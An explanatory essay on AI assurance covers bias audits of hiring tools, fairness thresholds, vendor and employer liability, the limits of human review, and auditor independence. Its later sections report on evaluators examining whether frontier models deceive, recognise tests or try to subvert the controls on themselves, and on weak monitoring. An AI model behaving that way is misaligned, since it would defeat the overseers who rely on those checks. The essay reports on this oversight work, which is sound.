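Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The ban applies to the result, which New York's audit law leaves to other legislation. But courts applying the ban will still need some way to recognise discrimination, so the argument over how to measure it is likely to recur there.

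### Four mismatches between method and question

The CDEI warned of four ways to use the wrong kind of assurance, and published audits from New York illustrate some of them.

An assessor may certify a system even when there is no standard to judge it against. The certificate then depends entirely on the assessor's opinion, so people may trust it too much or, sensibly, refuse to trust it at all. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that reported whether tools had "passed" various standards, even in audits where the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. They found no published audit in which it had failed a tool on anything. The auditor could have reported its ratios without a verdict, and readers would have lost nothing of value.

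An assessor may also offer certainty about effects that are uncertain. The CDEI gives the example of a guarantee that a system will not harm society, which could make harm more likely because people would take less care. Vendors can also claim such certainty on the basis of someone else's audit. According to Gerchick and colleagues, one vendor wrote that its bias audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. A defensible claim would have stated the ratios, the number of people with missing data and the range in which the true ratios could lie.

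Another mistake is to set one objective rule for a subjective question, such as what counts as fair. The CDEI notes that a fair distribution of outcomes in marketing is very different from a fair one in medicine. Suppose a hospital applied the four-fifths rule to software that refers patients for breast cancer treatment. Women get the disease about a hundred times as often as men, so to satisfy the rule the software would have to refer huge numbers of healthy men or turn away nearly all the women who needed treatment.

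The rule can give strange results in hiring too. To reach a ratio of 0.8 without changing anything for group A, the employer would have to pass 400 people from group B, which has only 200 qualified applicants. Some people would say this shows that the rule is unsuitable here, and others that the employer's definition of "qualified" excludes people who could learn the work in a month. The rule cannot settle that disagreement.

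Fixed rules are attractive because they are easy to audit. According to the CDEI, ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria, wants every rule to be binary, so that a system either complies or does not. A binary rule works well for checking whether an employer published its audit on time. But someone must choose a threshold before a binary rule can be used to judge whether a pay gap or pass-rate gap is acceptable, and readers cannot tell from the word "compliant" how contestable that choice was.

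The remaining mismatch is a long, open-ended review where a simple test would do, which wastes money rather than creating false confidence. If the employer wants to know whether the tool reads qualifications correctly, and everyone accepts a limit of one error in 100, it would be enough for the tool to process 299 representative applications without an error. A panel of experts that discussed the tool's accuracy for three months would cost far more and learn less about it.

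These mistakes are easiest to make when a single claim mixes several kinds of question. With the claim "The tool is fair and accurate", a test can settle whether the tool is accurate but not whether it is fair. An assessor who splits the claim can test accuracy quickly and spend the time saved on fairness.

### Agreeing on the measure before the limit

The CDEI thought fairness was worth measuring even before people agree on what is fair. It distinguished *measurement standards*, which define how to calculate something, from *performance standards*, which set an acceptable level. It thought universal performance standards for AI were unlikely, because opinions differ and the acceptable level depends on the use. But people who disagree about how large a gap is acceptable can still agree on how to calculate it.

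The CDEI therefore recommended starting with measurement standards and with *process standards*, which describe good management. Sustainability certification began in a similar way, with standards for farming practices, which inspectors could observe much more easily than the effects of farming on the environment.

The CDEI wanted a small number of well-defined measures of bias, published with guidance on where each one is suitable. Whoever sets a limit on bias could then do so without first inventing a measure. For example, a regulator might set a limit for recruitment, and an employer might write a stricter one into its contract with a vendor. The employer could also compare two vendors' products, which is hard if each vendor reports whichever statistic makes its own product look better.

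New York's experience supports this up to a point. Because the law prescribes a common ratio, Gerchick and colleagues could combine the work of 11 auditors in one dataset. They found that every ratio below 0.8 came from a comparison involving race rather than sex alone.

However, auditors did not all include the same groups when they looked for the highest rate. As a result, 54% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio above 1, which should never happen because the auditor divides by the highest rate. So a measurement standard needs more detail than a one-line formula, and probably some checking. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a standard format and a central public collection of audits, because some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

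The choice of measure also affects the argument about the limit. A tool that shows a gap between 50% and 20% for groups A and B under a law requiring only selection rates would look perfectly even-handed under a law requiring only precision. An employer could avoid much of this problem by publishing four numbers for each group: how many qualified and unqualified applicants the tool passed, and how many of each it rejected. Anyone could calculate all the rates from these. Readers would still disagree about which gap matters most and whether the employer's test of "qualified" was any good, but a vendor could no longer win the argument by omitting an inconvenient rate.

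## Who has the knowledge and responsibility to judge

An employer that has all four numbers for each group still has to decide which gap matters most and how large a gap to accept. The CDEI's third factor, where expertise and responsibility for judgement should lie, is about who makes such decisions. Judging an AI system involves at least four tasks, and the same person is rarely best placed to do them all:

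- choosing the criteria, such as the share of qualified applicants the sifting tool rejects
- setting the threshold, such as no more than 5%
- assessing the evidence that the tool meets it
- answering for the decision to deploy the tool

The parties who could do these tasks know different things and have different interests:

| Party | What it knows best | What it stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
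| Developer (the vendor) | How it built and tested the tool | Sales and reputation |
| Deployer (the employer) | The job and how recruiters use the scores | Recruiters' time, good recruits, lawsuits |
| Outside expert | Methods of testing, and results for similar tools | Fees and reputation |
| Regulator | The law, and complaints about many companies | Blame for a scandal, or for blocking a useful product |
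| Affected people (the applicants) | Their own circumstances and what a rejection costs them | A job |

The vendor is well placed to suggest criteria because it knows what it can measure, but it benefits from criteria that its tool already meets. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the UK's defence laboratory, distinguishes verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks it against the user's need. The vendor can verify the tool alone, but it needs the employer's knowledge of the job to validate it. Applicants may know of problems that the vendor and the employer have both missed. For example, an applicant who spent a year in hospital may be the first to ask how the tool scores gaps in a CV. An expert can add criteria that have proved useful elsewhere, and a regulator can say which criteria the law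 requires.

The best threshold depends on who bears the cost of each kind of error. Suppose an interview with an unqualified applicant wastes *W*, rejecting a qualified one loses *M*, and an applicant has a probability *q* of being qualified. An interview is worthwhile if *q*·*M* is at least (1 − *q*)·*W*, which means:

*q* ≥ *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If *W* is £100 and the employer loses £400 by missing a good recruit, it should interview anyone with at least a 20% chance of being qualified. If the rejected applicant also loses £1,500, their combined *M* is £1,900 and the threshold falls to 5%. An applicant who bears none of the cost of interviews would prefer a threshold of zero. People could prefer different thresholds even if they agreed on every fact about the tool. The calculation assumes that the employer can add interviews, since with a fixed number of places one applicant's gain is another's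 loss. An expert can do the arithmetic but has no special authority to decide whose losses count. A regulator has a better claim to decide that, though it may not know how large the losses are.

Outside experts are usually best at assessing evidence, with help from the vendor, which knows the flaws in its data. Regulators can compare the results with complaints about other products. Most applicants can't check a statistical test, but they can report what it missed.

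Whoever is responsible for deploying an AI system has to justify the decision and accept the consequences if it was wrong. That should be someone who had the power to refuse deployment, usually the deployer. The vendor can be responsible for its product, the auditor for its report and the regulator for its rules, but none of them decided to use the system on a particular group of applicants.

### Agreement from people who cannot check

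The CDEI argued that when people dispute the criteria, the responsible party and the assessor can't settle them alone. For trust to be justified, the assurance user must set the criteria or at least agree to them. Otherwise, an assessment can be accurate and still give the user no reason to trust the system. For example, an employer worried about missing good recruits gains little from a certificate showing equal precision.

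The user may lack the skill to make this judgement, as the CDEI recognised. TEA Platform quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who wrote that "active checking of information is pretty hard for many of us". A personnel manager might agree to equal precision because it sounds fair, without realising how it affects the other error rates.

Separating the four tasks makes this difficulty smaller. To agree to a criterion, the manager has to understand its consequences, but she doesn't need to be able to test it. In the earlier example of groups A and B, an adviser could give her three options:

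- leave unqualified applicants from group A four times as likely to get an interview as those from group B
- interview 180 more unqualified people from group B
- reject about 260 more qualified people from group A

She can choose between these without knowing any statistics. She still has to trust that the adviser counted correctly and did not leave out a better option.

Which user agrees also matters, because the employer and the applicants both rely on the assessment, and the employer might accept a threshold that applicants would not. The CDEI did not say whose agreement should prevail. In its table of roles, affected individuals are the only group with no part in demonstrating that a system deserves trust, so the agreement will usually come from the buyer.

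### Four ways to help the user decide

A regulator or legislature can set the threshold for everyone. According to the CDEI, governments hesitate to do this because they may set the bar too low or follow popular sentiment if they act too early, and because some questions of fairness may be beyond the proper scope of the state. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 nevertheless sets a standard for self-driving cars. The government's safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

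The "careful and competent" standard means that buyers don't each have to decide how safe a car should be. It is also stricter than a comparison with average drivers, because the average includes drunk and reckless ones. Waymo's comparison with human drivers would therefore not show that its cars meet the standard. Somebody still has to turn "careful and competent" into a number, but that is a narrower, more technical question.

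Professional advisers can help where no such standard exists. According to ICAEW's *How assurance helps to support AI adoption*, the consumer goods company Unilever uses an outside firm, Holistic AI, for an impartial view of whether its AI systems are effective and fair. It then gives each tool a traffic-light rating. Tools that could trigger a reputational, safety or material financial risk start as red. Managers can use the rating without understanding the tests behind it, but Unilever still chooses the criteria, and two of the three risks are mainly to the company itself. The example suggests that a large company finds such advice worth having, but it doesn't show that the advice prevents harm.

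Accountants would like to do more of the work of assessing AI systems. *AI assessments*, from the accountancy body ACCA, describes them as "already equipped to evaluate systems". They are probably equipped to check records and procedures, but that does not qualify them to judge a medical tool. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* recommends a team with several kinds of expertise, because AI has technical, ethical, legal and social risks.

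Ethics committees can debate criteria and thresholds, but they often lack the power to enforce their conclusions. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The next year, the board advised against using facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. In 2022, the board voted 8–4 against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced it was developing such drones anyway. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

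Public participation can give people affected by an AI system's errors a say in how it is judged. In 2019, two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members, met for five days to consider how to weigh an AI system's accuracy against explanations of its decisions. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported that jurors generally preferred accuracy when the system diagnosed strokes or matched donated kidneys with patients. In recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanation at least as much as accuracy. People without technical training can reasonably make these distinctions, but nobody was required to follow the juries' conclusions.

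People with less time may find AI assurance harder to understand. Thinks Strategy and Insight's *Public attitudes towards AI assurance* reports that participants in UK research understood assurance of safety and security better than assurance of fairness. They questioned how anyone could check an AI system for fairness and how important such a check was.

Participation changed the American system for allocating donated kidneys, though that system uses a formula rather than modern AI. Experts proposed giving much more weight to the years of life each patient would gain from a transplant. Critics objected that this would disadvantage older patients. The system that began in December 2014 uses expected survival mainly to match the best 20% of kidneys with the 20% of patients likely to live longest after a transplant. Doctors' ability to estimate survival did not entitle them to decide how much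 it should count. The process took about ten years, far longer than an employer could spend choosing software.

### "It's only a tool"

Even with agreed criteria, developers and deployers can each hold the other responsible for failures. As the CDEI described the dispute in 2021, developers may say that they provide a tool and executives must use it correctly, while executives may say that developers must make the tool work. Both can be right, for example if a vendor tests its hiring software on warehouse jobs and an employer uses it to choose accountants. The vendor's tests may have been sound for their purpose, and the employer may not have known how narrow they were.

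A British court considered a similar gap in 2020. South Wales Police had used facial recognition in public, and the software's supplier would not disclose details of its training data. The Court of Appeal ruled that the police had breached their equality duty because they had never satisfied themselves that the software was free of racial or sex bias. The judges did not find that it was biased. They accepted that the supplier might have commercial reasons for secrecy, but said the police still had to meet the duty and could not delegate it.

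The argument has reached a federal court in San Francisco, where Derek Mobley is suing Workday rather than the employers that rejected him. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and that every one of them turned him down. Workday argued that it simply supplied a tool that applied employers' criteria, according to Mondaq's *Mobley v. Workday*. Mobley also alleged that some rejections arrived outside business hours and almost immediately after he applied, which an auditor who looked only at pass rates could easily have missed.

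In July 2024, the court allowed the case to continue. Its order, *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), cites Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward in the recruiting process". The court held that a vendor may be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting candidates (Cooley, *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, 2024).

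The court distinguished this from ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the company that made it is not the employer's agent. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) describes how the court applied this distinction in May 2025, when it let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. They can join only if their applications went through Workday AI features that the employer had switched on. Screening by the employer's own criteria does not count.

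The distinction is clear for a spreadsheet but harder to apply when the employer and the vendor both influence a score. For example, an employer might ask for recent experience, and the vendor's AI might penalise long career breaks more than the employer intended. The court has put off deciding whether any unequal effect comes from employers' preferences or Workday's algorithms.

The evidence needed to answer that question is also divided. The employers who are Workday's customers hold the applicant data, Workday holds the results of its own bias tests, and the applicants have neither. In May 2026, the court refused to make Workday hand over the data or the tests, CDF Labor Law (2026) reports. The employers own the data, and the tests are legally privileged because Workday's lawyers selected the data for them and used the results to give legal advice. Strydom advises employers to gather their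 own evidence of fairness, because they can't count on the vendor's tests to defend their decisions.

In June 2026, the judge also allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment, to reject people. Workday replied that its tools make no hiring decisions and look only at qualifications, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The court has not decided whether the software discriminates. In March 2027, it is due to consider whether the case can proceed as a full class action.

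### How the law divides the duties

The EU's AI Act gives both companies duties. Once its rules for recruitment tools apply in December 2027, they will divide the four tasks roughly as follows:

| Task | Vendor (provider) | Employer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing criteria | Designs and tests the tool for a stated purpose | Uses it according to the instructions |
| Setting thresholds | States how accurate the tool is | Decides how to use the scores |
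| Assessing evidence | Checks the tool against the Act's requirements | Monitors the tool and keeps its logs for at least six months |
| Answering for deployment | Signs the declaration of conformity | Assigns trained people to oversee the tool and tells applicants about it |

The threshold row is the weakest because the Act sets no maximum gap between groups. The vendor must state how accurate its tool is and look for bias in its data, but both companies could do everything in the table and still disagree about whether a particular gap was too large.

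European data protection law can also hold a developer responsible for a decision that its customer appears to make. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that credit scoring by SCHUFA, a German company that sells scores to lenders, was itself an automated decision if lenders "draw strongly" on the score. The American court in the Workday case similarly looked at the software's role in the decision, regardless of which company sent the rejection.

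Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the company responsible for a self-driving system answers for how the car drives while it is driving itself, and the person in the driver's seat keeps other duties, such as insurance. This simple division works because the company controls the driving almost completely. A vendor of recruitment software has less control because the employer writes the job advert, chooses the settings and decides what to do with the scores.

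### When the developer does not know the use

General-purpose models make this dispute harder to settle because they involve another company, and the original developer knows less about how the model will be used. A tool that sifts job applications might run on one company's language model, with instructions written by a software vendor and settings chosen by the employer. The model's developer may never have tested it on job applications, the vendor can't inspect its training data, and the employer may not know which model it is. If the tool rejects too many people from one neighbourhood, each company can truthfully say that its own part passed testing.

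An employer can also paste job applications into a general chatbot instead of using a vendor's system. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use. The employer would then have to show that the chatbot met the Act's requirements, with far less information about it than a provider normally has.

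Article 25 of the Act requires the original provider to supply information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could therefore avoid this duty with a sentence in its terms. That is fair to a developer that never wanted its product used for hiring, and it gives employers a good reason to read the terms first. But an employer that uses the chatbot for hiring anyway bears all the responsibility under the law, even though it has the least technical knowledge.

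### A framework that leaves the responsibilities blank

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried to organise these responsibilities in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. In their framework, an outside assessor first names the people who fill six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities. A grid should then record how much responsibility each group had at each stage of the project, from deciding what problem to solve to monitoring the finished system.

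The researchers left the cells blank because the right answer may differ between systems, though they expected some patterns, such as developers bearing heavy responsibility when they build the statistical model. An assessor can therefore use the grid to find a stage that nobody took responsibility for, but not to settle a dispute between a vendor and an employer over who should have taken it.

The assessor interviews people in each role, asking, among other things, who takes accountability when something goes wrong, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor uses a scoring guide to rate both the process and its results at each stage as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. The final report gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest grade means the assessor did not get enough access to judge.

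The researchers tried the framework on two systems. One was a company's tool for labelling business documents, which was no longer in use, and the other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. They also showed the framework to six experts in a ten-minute presentation and asked for their views.

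The interviews showed that leaders had pushed for the document tool partly to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. The team had not consulted the intended users enough, and a designer described the work as "building something that no one was asking for". In the housing project, a staff member who used the tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out.

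Responsibility was also harder to trace than it appears in the grid. Four of the 11 interviewees had more than one role, and three successive teams had worked on the housing tool. Some people therefore had to answer for decisions others had made. Experts wanted an extra role, "integrators", for companies that build on other firms' models. One expert found the framework less suitable for general-purpose systems.

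The trial is better evidence that the questions are useful than that the grades are accurate. The researchers used what they learned from the document tool to design the scoring guide, then applied the guide to the same tool. They did not collect data on either system's results, although the framework is supposed to assess results as well as process. They interviewed nobody from the affected communities, and one user of the housing tool doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions. The researchers call their evidence exploratory. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance, helped fund the work.

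### Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Many rules try to settle responsibility by requiring a human to make the final decision, as Canada does at Level III and above. Such a rule prevents errors only if people notice when the AI is wrong.

People who use AI recommendations in hiring often don't correct for their bias. In 2025, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington reported an experiment in which 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, people favoured the same candidates up to 90% of the time. The participants were online volunteers with no stake in the result, so real recruiters might be more careful, though a backlog of applications could make them less so.

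Expertise helps people judge an AI's output, but not enough. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing a rating for each one that they were told came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of those ratings wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
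| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong, and all three groups rejected some of its correct ratings. If the same rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, letting the most experienced group make the final decision would reduce accuracy to less than 80%.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024 when they combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments used older AI systems, so human review may now reduce accuracy in more tasks than it did then.

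Some of the evidence is positive. In a 2020 paper, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A fault had caused the county's software to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. It probably helped that the staff had information from the calls that the software did not use. A recruiter who sees only the CV that the tool scored doesn't have this advantage.

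The design of the review matters too. In experiments that Zana Buçinca and colleagues published in 2021, people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to make their own decision first or wait for the advice. But they liked these designs less, so a busy recruitment department might switch them off.

In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly could not do what the policies required. He proposed that agencies be required to show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. An employer could test its recruiters with planted errors, as Srivastava does with people who review refunds. If the recruiters caught 20% of the errors, the employer could treat their review as a weak check and spend more on testing the tool.

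Having a person decide can be valuable even if they catch few errors, because an applicant may want somebody who can listen to an objection and change the result. But a rule that names a human decision-maker can put the blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A recruiter who has to read 300 scored applications in an afternoon has less than a minute for each, so the manager who chose the tool and set that workload is much more responsible for any mistakes.

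## When the judge must be independent

The manager who chose the sifting tool and the vendor that sold it would both like to hear that it works, but they also know more about it than any outsider. An independent judge has less of a conflict of interest but usually knows less about the tool, and views differ on when that trade-off is worthwhile.

### Three positions on outside assessors

The CDEI said in 2021 that independent outsiders were essential for compliance assurance, including setting standards, but not for risk assurance. It expected organisations to use both kinds of assurance. A developer would look for bias with its own red team and impact assessment, and an outside body would then test the results.

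The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, describes outside assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) as a complement to internal safety work, never a replacement, because internal teams know their systems in depth. It lists three jobs for outsiders: confirming the developer's own evaluations, testing a model by different methods, and supplying skills or staff that the developer lacks. The Forum's members would be the ones assessed, so they have an interest in deciding for themselves when to bring in outsiders.

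Some evaluation jobs need more independence than others. A biologist who helps a developer design a test of weapons knowledge mainly needs to know biology. Someone asked to confirm that a model falls just short of a danger threshold must also be free to report that the model has reached it.

Brundage and colleagues, who proposed the four AI Assurance Levels, want assessors to be more independent as the level rises. This fits the purpose of the upper levels, which is to catch companies that deceive their auditors. An assessor who depends on the company's goodwill may still be good at finding mistakes the company wants to find.

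The CDEI's rule is weakest for questions that are both open-ended and dangerous. If there is a pass mark, an auditor who wants to please a client usually has to misstate a number. With an open question, the auditor can leave out a harm or call it "moderate", and dishonesty would be hard to prove. However, insiders are more likely to know where the harms are. It may be best for the employer's staff to explore what could go wrong and for somebody else to decide whether their findings support a claim of safety, at least when most of the loss would fall on applicants.

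### An experiment on who pays the auditor

The best evidence on paying assessors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required many polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid an outside firm to measure its pollution and send a report to the state regulator.

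The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. They left about half the plants under the old system and randomly selected the rest for a new one, which made four changes:

- The trial assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of an honest audit.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
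- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that they picked passing numbers rather than measured badly.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so they evidently knew how to measure pollution.

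The trial introduced the changes as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment, central payment or repeat checks would achieve alone. But it does show that having a separate organisation do the audits was not enough, because the old system already used third-party auditors and they still passed most of the plants that were over the limit.

### How far the result carries over to AI

New York's audits of hiring tools look a lot like the old system in Gujarat. An employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor, who calculates a ratio that looks much better above 0.8 than below it. Anyone with the original records could repeat the calculation, but the law does not require anyone to do so. The city could pool the fees, assign auditors at random and pay a second auditor to redo one audit in five, or about 23 of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues found.

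Gujarat's regulator could punish plants that broke the pollution limit, and even close them. New York's audit law sets no limit on bias, so Gujarat's more truthful reports would probably be easier to reproduce there than its reduction in harm.

The experiment applies less directly to assessments of frontier AI, because honest assessors can reach different conclusions about whether a company's models might sabotage its research, whereas two engineers can measure the same chimney and compare numbers. Random assignment also works only if many assessors could do the same job.

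Some of the best-known assessors don't charge a fee, so a central pool would not change their incentives. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that the nonprofit accepts no compensation for this work. METR is funded by donors and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It does get large amounts of free use of those companies' models, for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations.

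An assessor that takes no money can still depend on access. The nonprofit METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot assessment of four AI companies, that its need for good relationships with companies had influenced its process and some of its judgement calls. METR might not be invited back after a harsh report, much as a Gujarat auditor might have lost next year's contract after a harsh reading.

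Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants would generally consider it a conflict of interest to audit somebody they had lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under such rules. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

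The point about authority is the most serious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank cannot remove them because it dislikes their findings. Gyges goes too far in dismissing METR altogether, though, because METR has published findings that Anthropic presumably did not welcome.

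### Assessors inside AI companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, was seeking to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, but its reasons are good.

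Anthropic was the first of the two companies to announce its arrangement, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require narrow redactions of sensitive information. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

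A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The arrangements also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

The OpenAI pilots are fairly short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to examine how well the company's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will look at four things:

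- whether training rewards subversion
- whether tests can bring it out
- whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally
- whether anyone could detect it in the models' reasoning

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. The narrower pilot could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them doing so, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

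Apollo had treated the right to explain its working conditions in public as an essential part of the agreement. This right matters to readers because, if Apollo finds no subversion, they will know to ask whether it had enough access to find any. Without that information, a narrow assessment could look reassuring.

The assessors also have different financial ties. Apollo markets its own monitoring product, Watcher. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in 2025 in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors. That investment might tempt Goodfire to be too harsh on OpenAI. Neither tie shows that the work will be biased, but readers should know about both.

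### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They started before METR received employee-like access, and they based the review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither, and they made only minor changes in response to its comments.

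The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they thought it was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

How long the assurance lasts depends on why the risk is low. Suppose an auditor agrees that the sifting tool is harmless, but only because recruiters ignore its scores. The employer could not rely on that conclusion once recruiters started to follow the scores. Likewise, a conclusion that rests on what a model cannot do may not hold for the next model.

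The doubt about detection is just as important. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that a company's method reports "low" in 95% of cases where the risk is low and 80% of cases where it is high. After a report of "low", the chance that the risk is high is:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 17%

The report has barely changed the chance that the risk is high. If the method reported "low" in only 10% of high-risk cases, that chance would fall to under 3%. This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how an assessor can agree with a company's conclusion while giving its evidence little weight.

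Even this light review depended on access to Anthropic's internal report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But the reviewers could not look beyond the internal report to check whether its examples were typical.

METR had much more access when it examined a different part of the same report, on whether AI could automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other data. It agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's previous report on the subject using some non-public material. It agreed with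 that report's conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

Reviewers with deeper access did not overturn the overall verdict. Their access seems to have let them disagree more specifically, about whether a particular line had been crossed. But the reviews covered different models and subjects, so access may not fully explain the disagreement.

Redactions made METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) harder for others to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly where evidence is missing, but they cannot examine it.

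Secrecy is a good argument for Brundage and colleagues' position. If an assessor publishes all the evidence, others can fairly easily challenge a biased conclusion, but when most of the best evidence is secret, the public has to rely on the assessor's judgement. It is then much more important that the assessor has nothing to gain from a particular answer.

### Checking the checkers

Most buyers can't assess an AI system or an auditor's competence. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to help them.

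*Professionalisation* means certifying or registering individual assessors, as the UK Cyber Security Council does for people who work in computer security. The government thought this approach had the most potential in the near term because it could show buyers that a firm employs qualified people. But it needs supporting training courses, and the government thought it might be premature to create a regulated professional body immediately.

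*Process certification* gives a quality mark to a method, such as a particular way of doing a bias audit. It could make audits by different firms more consistent, but it is slow and expensive, and auditors often combine methods to suit the client. A certificate could also make it harder for a firm to update its methods and suggest a consensus that does not exist. The second worry is real, because there is still a dispute over which fairness measure matters most.

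*Accreditation* applies to organisations. The national accreditation body, UKAS, checks that a certifier or testing laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent. In 2025, UKAS was piloting accreditation for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. UKAS would check the certifier, and the certifier would check how the vendor manages its AI work. The vendor could therefore pass even if its sifting tool rejects too many people from one neighbourhood.

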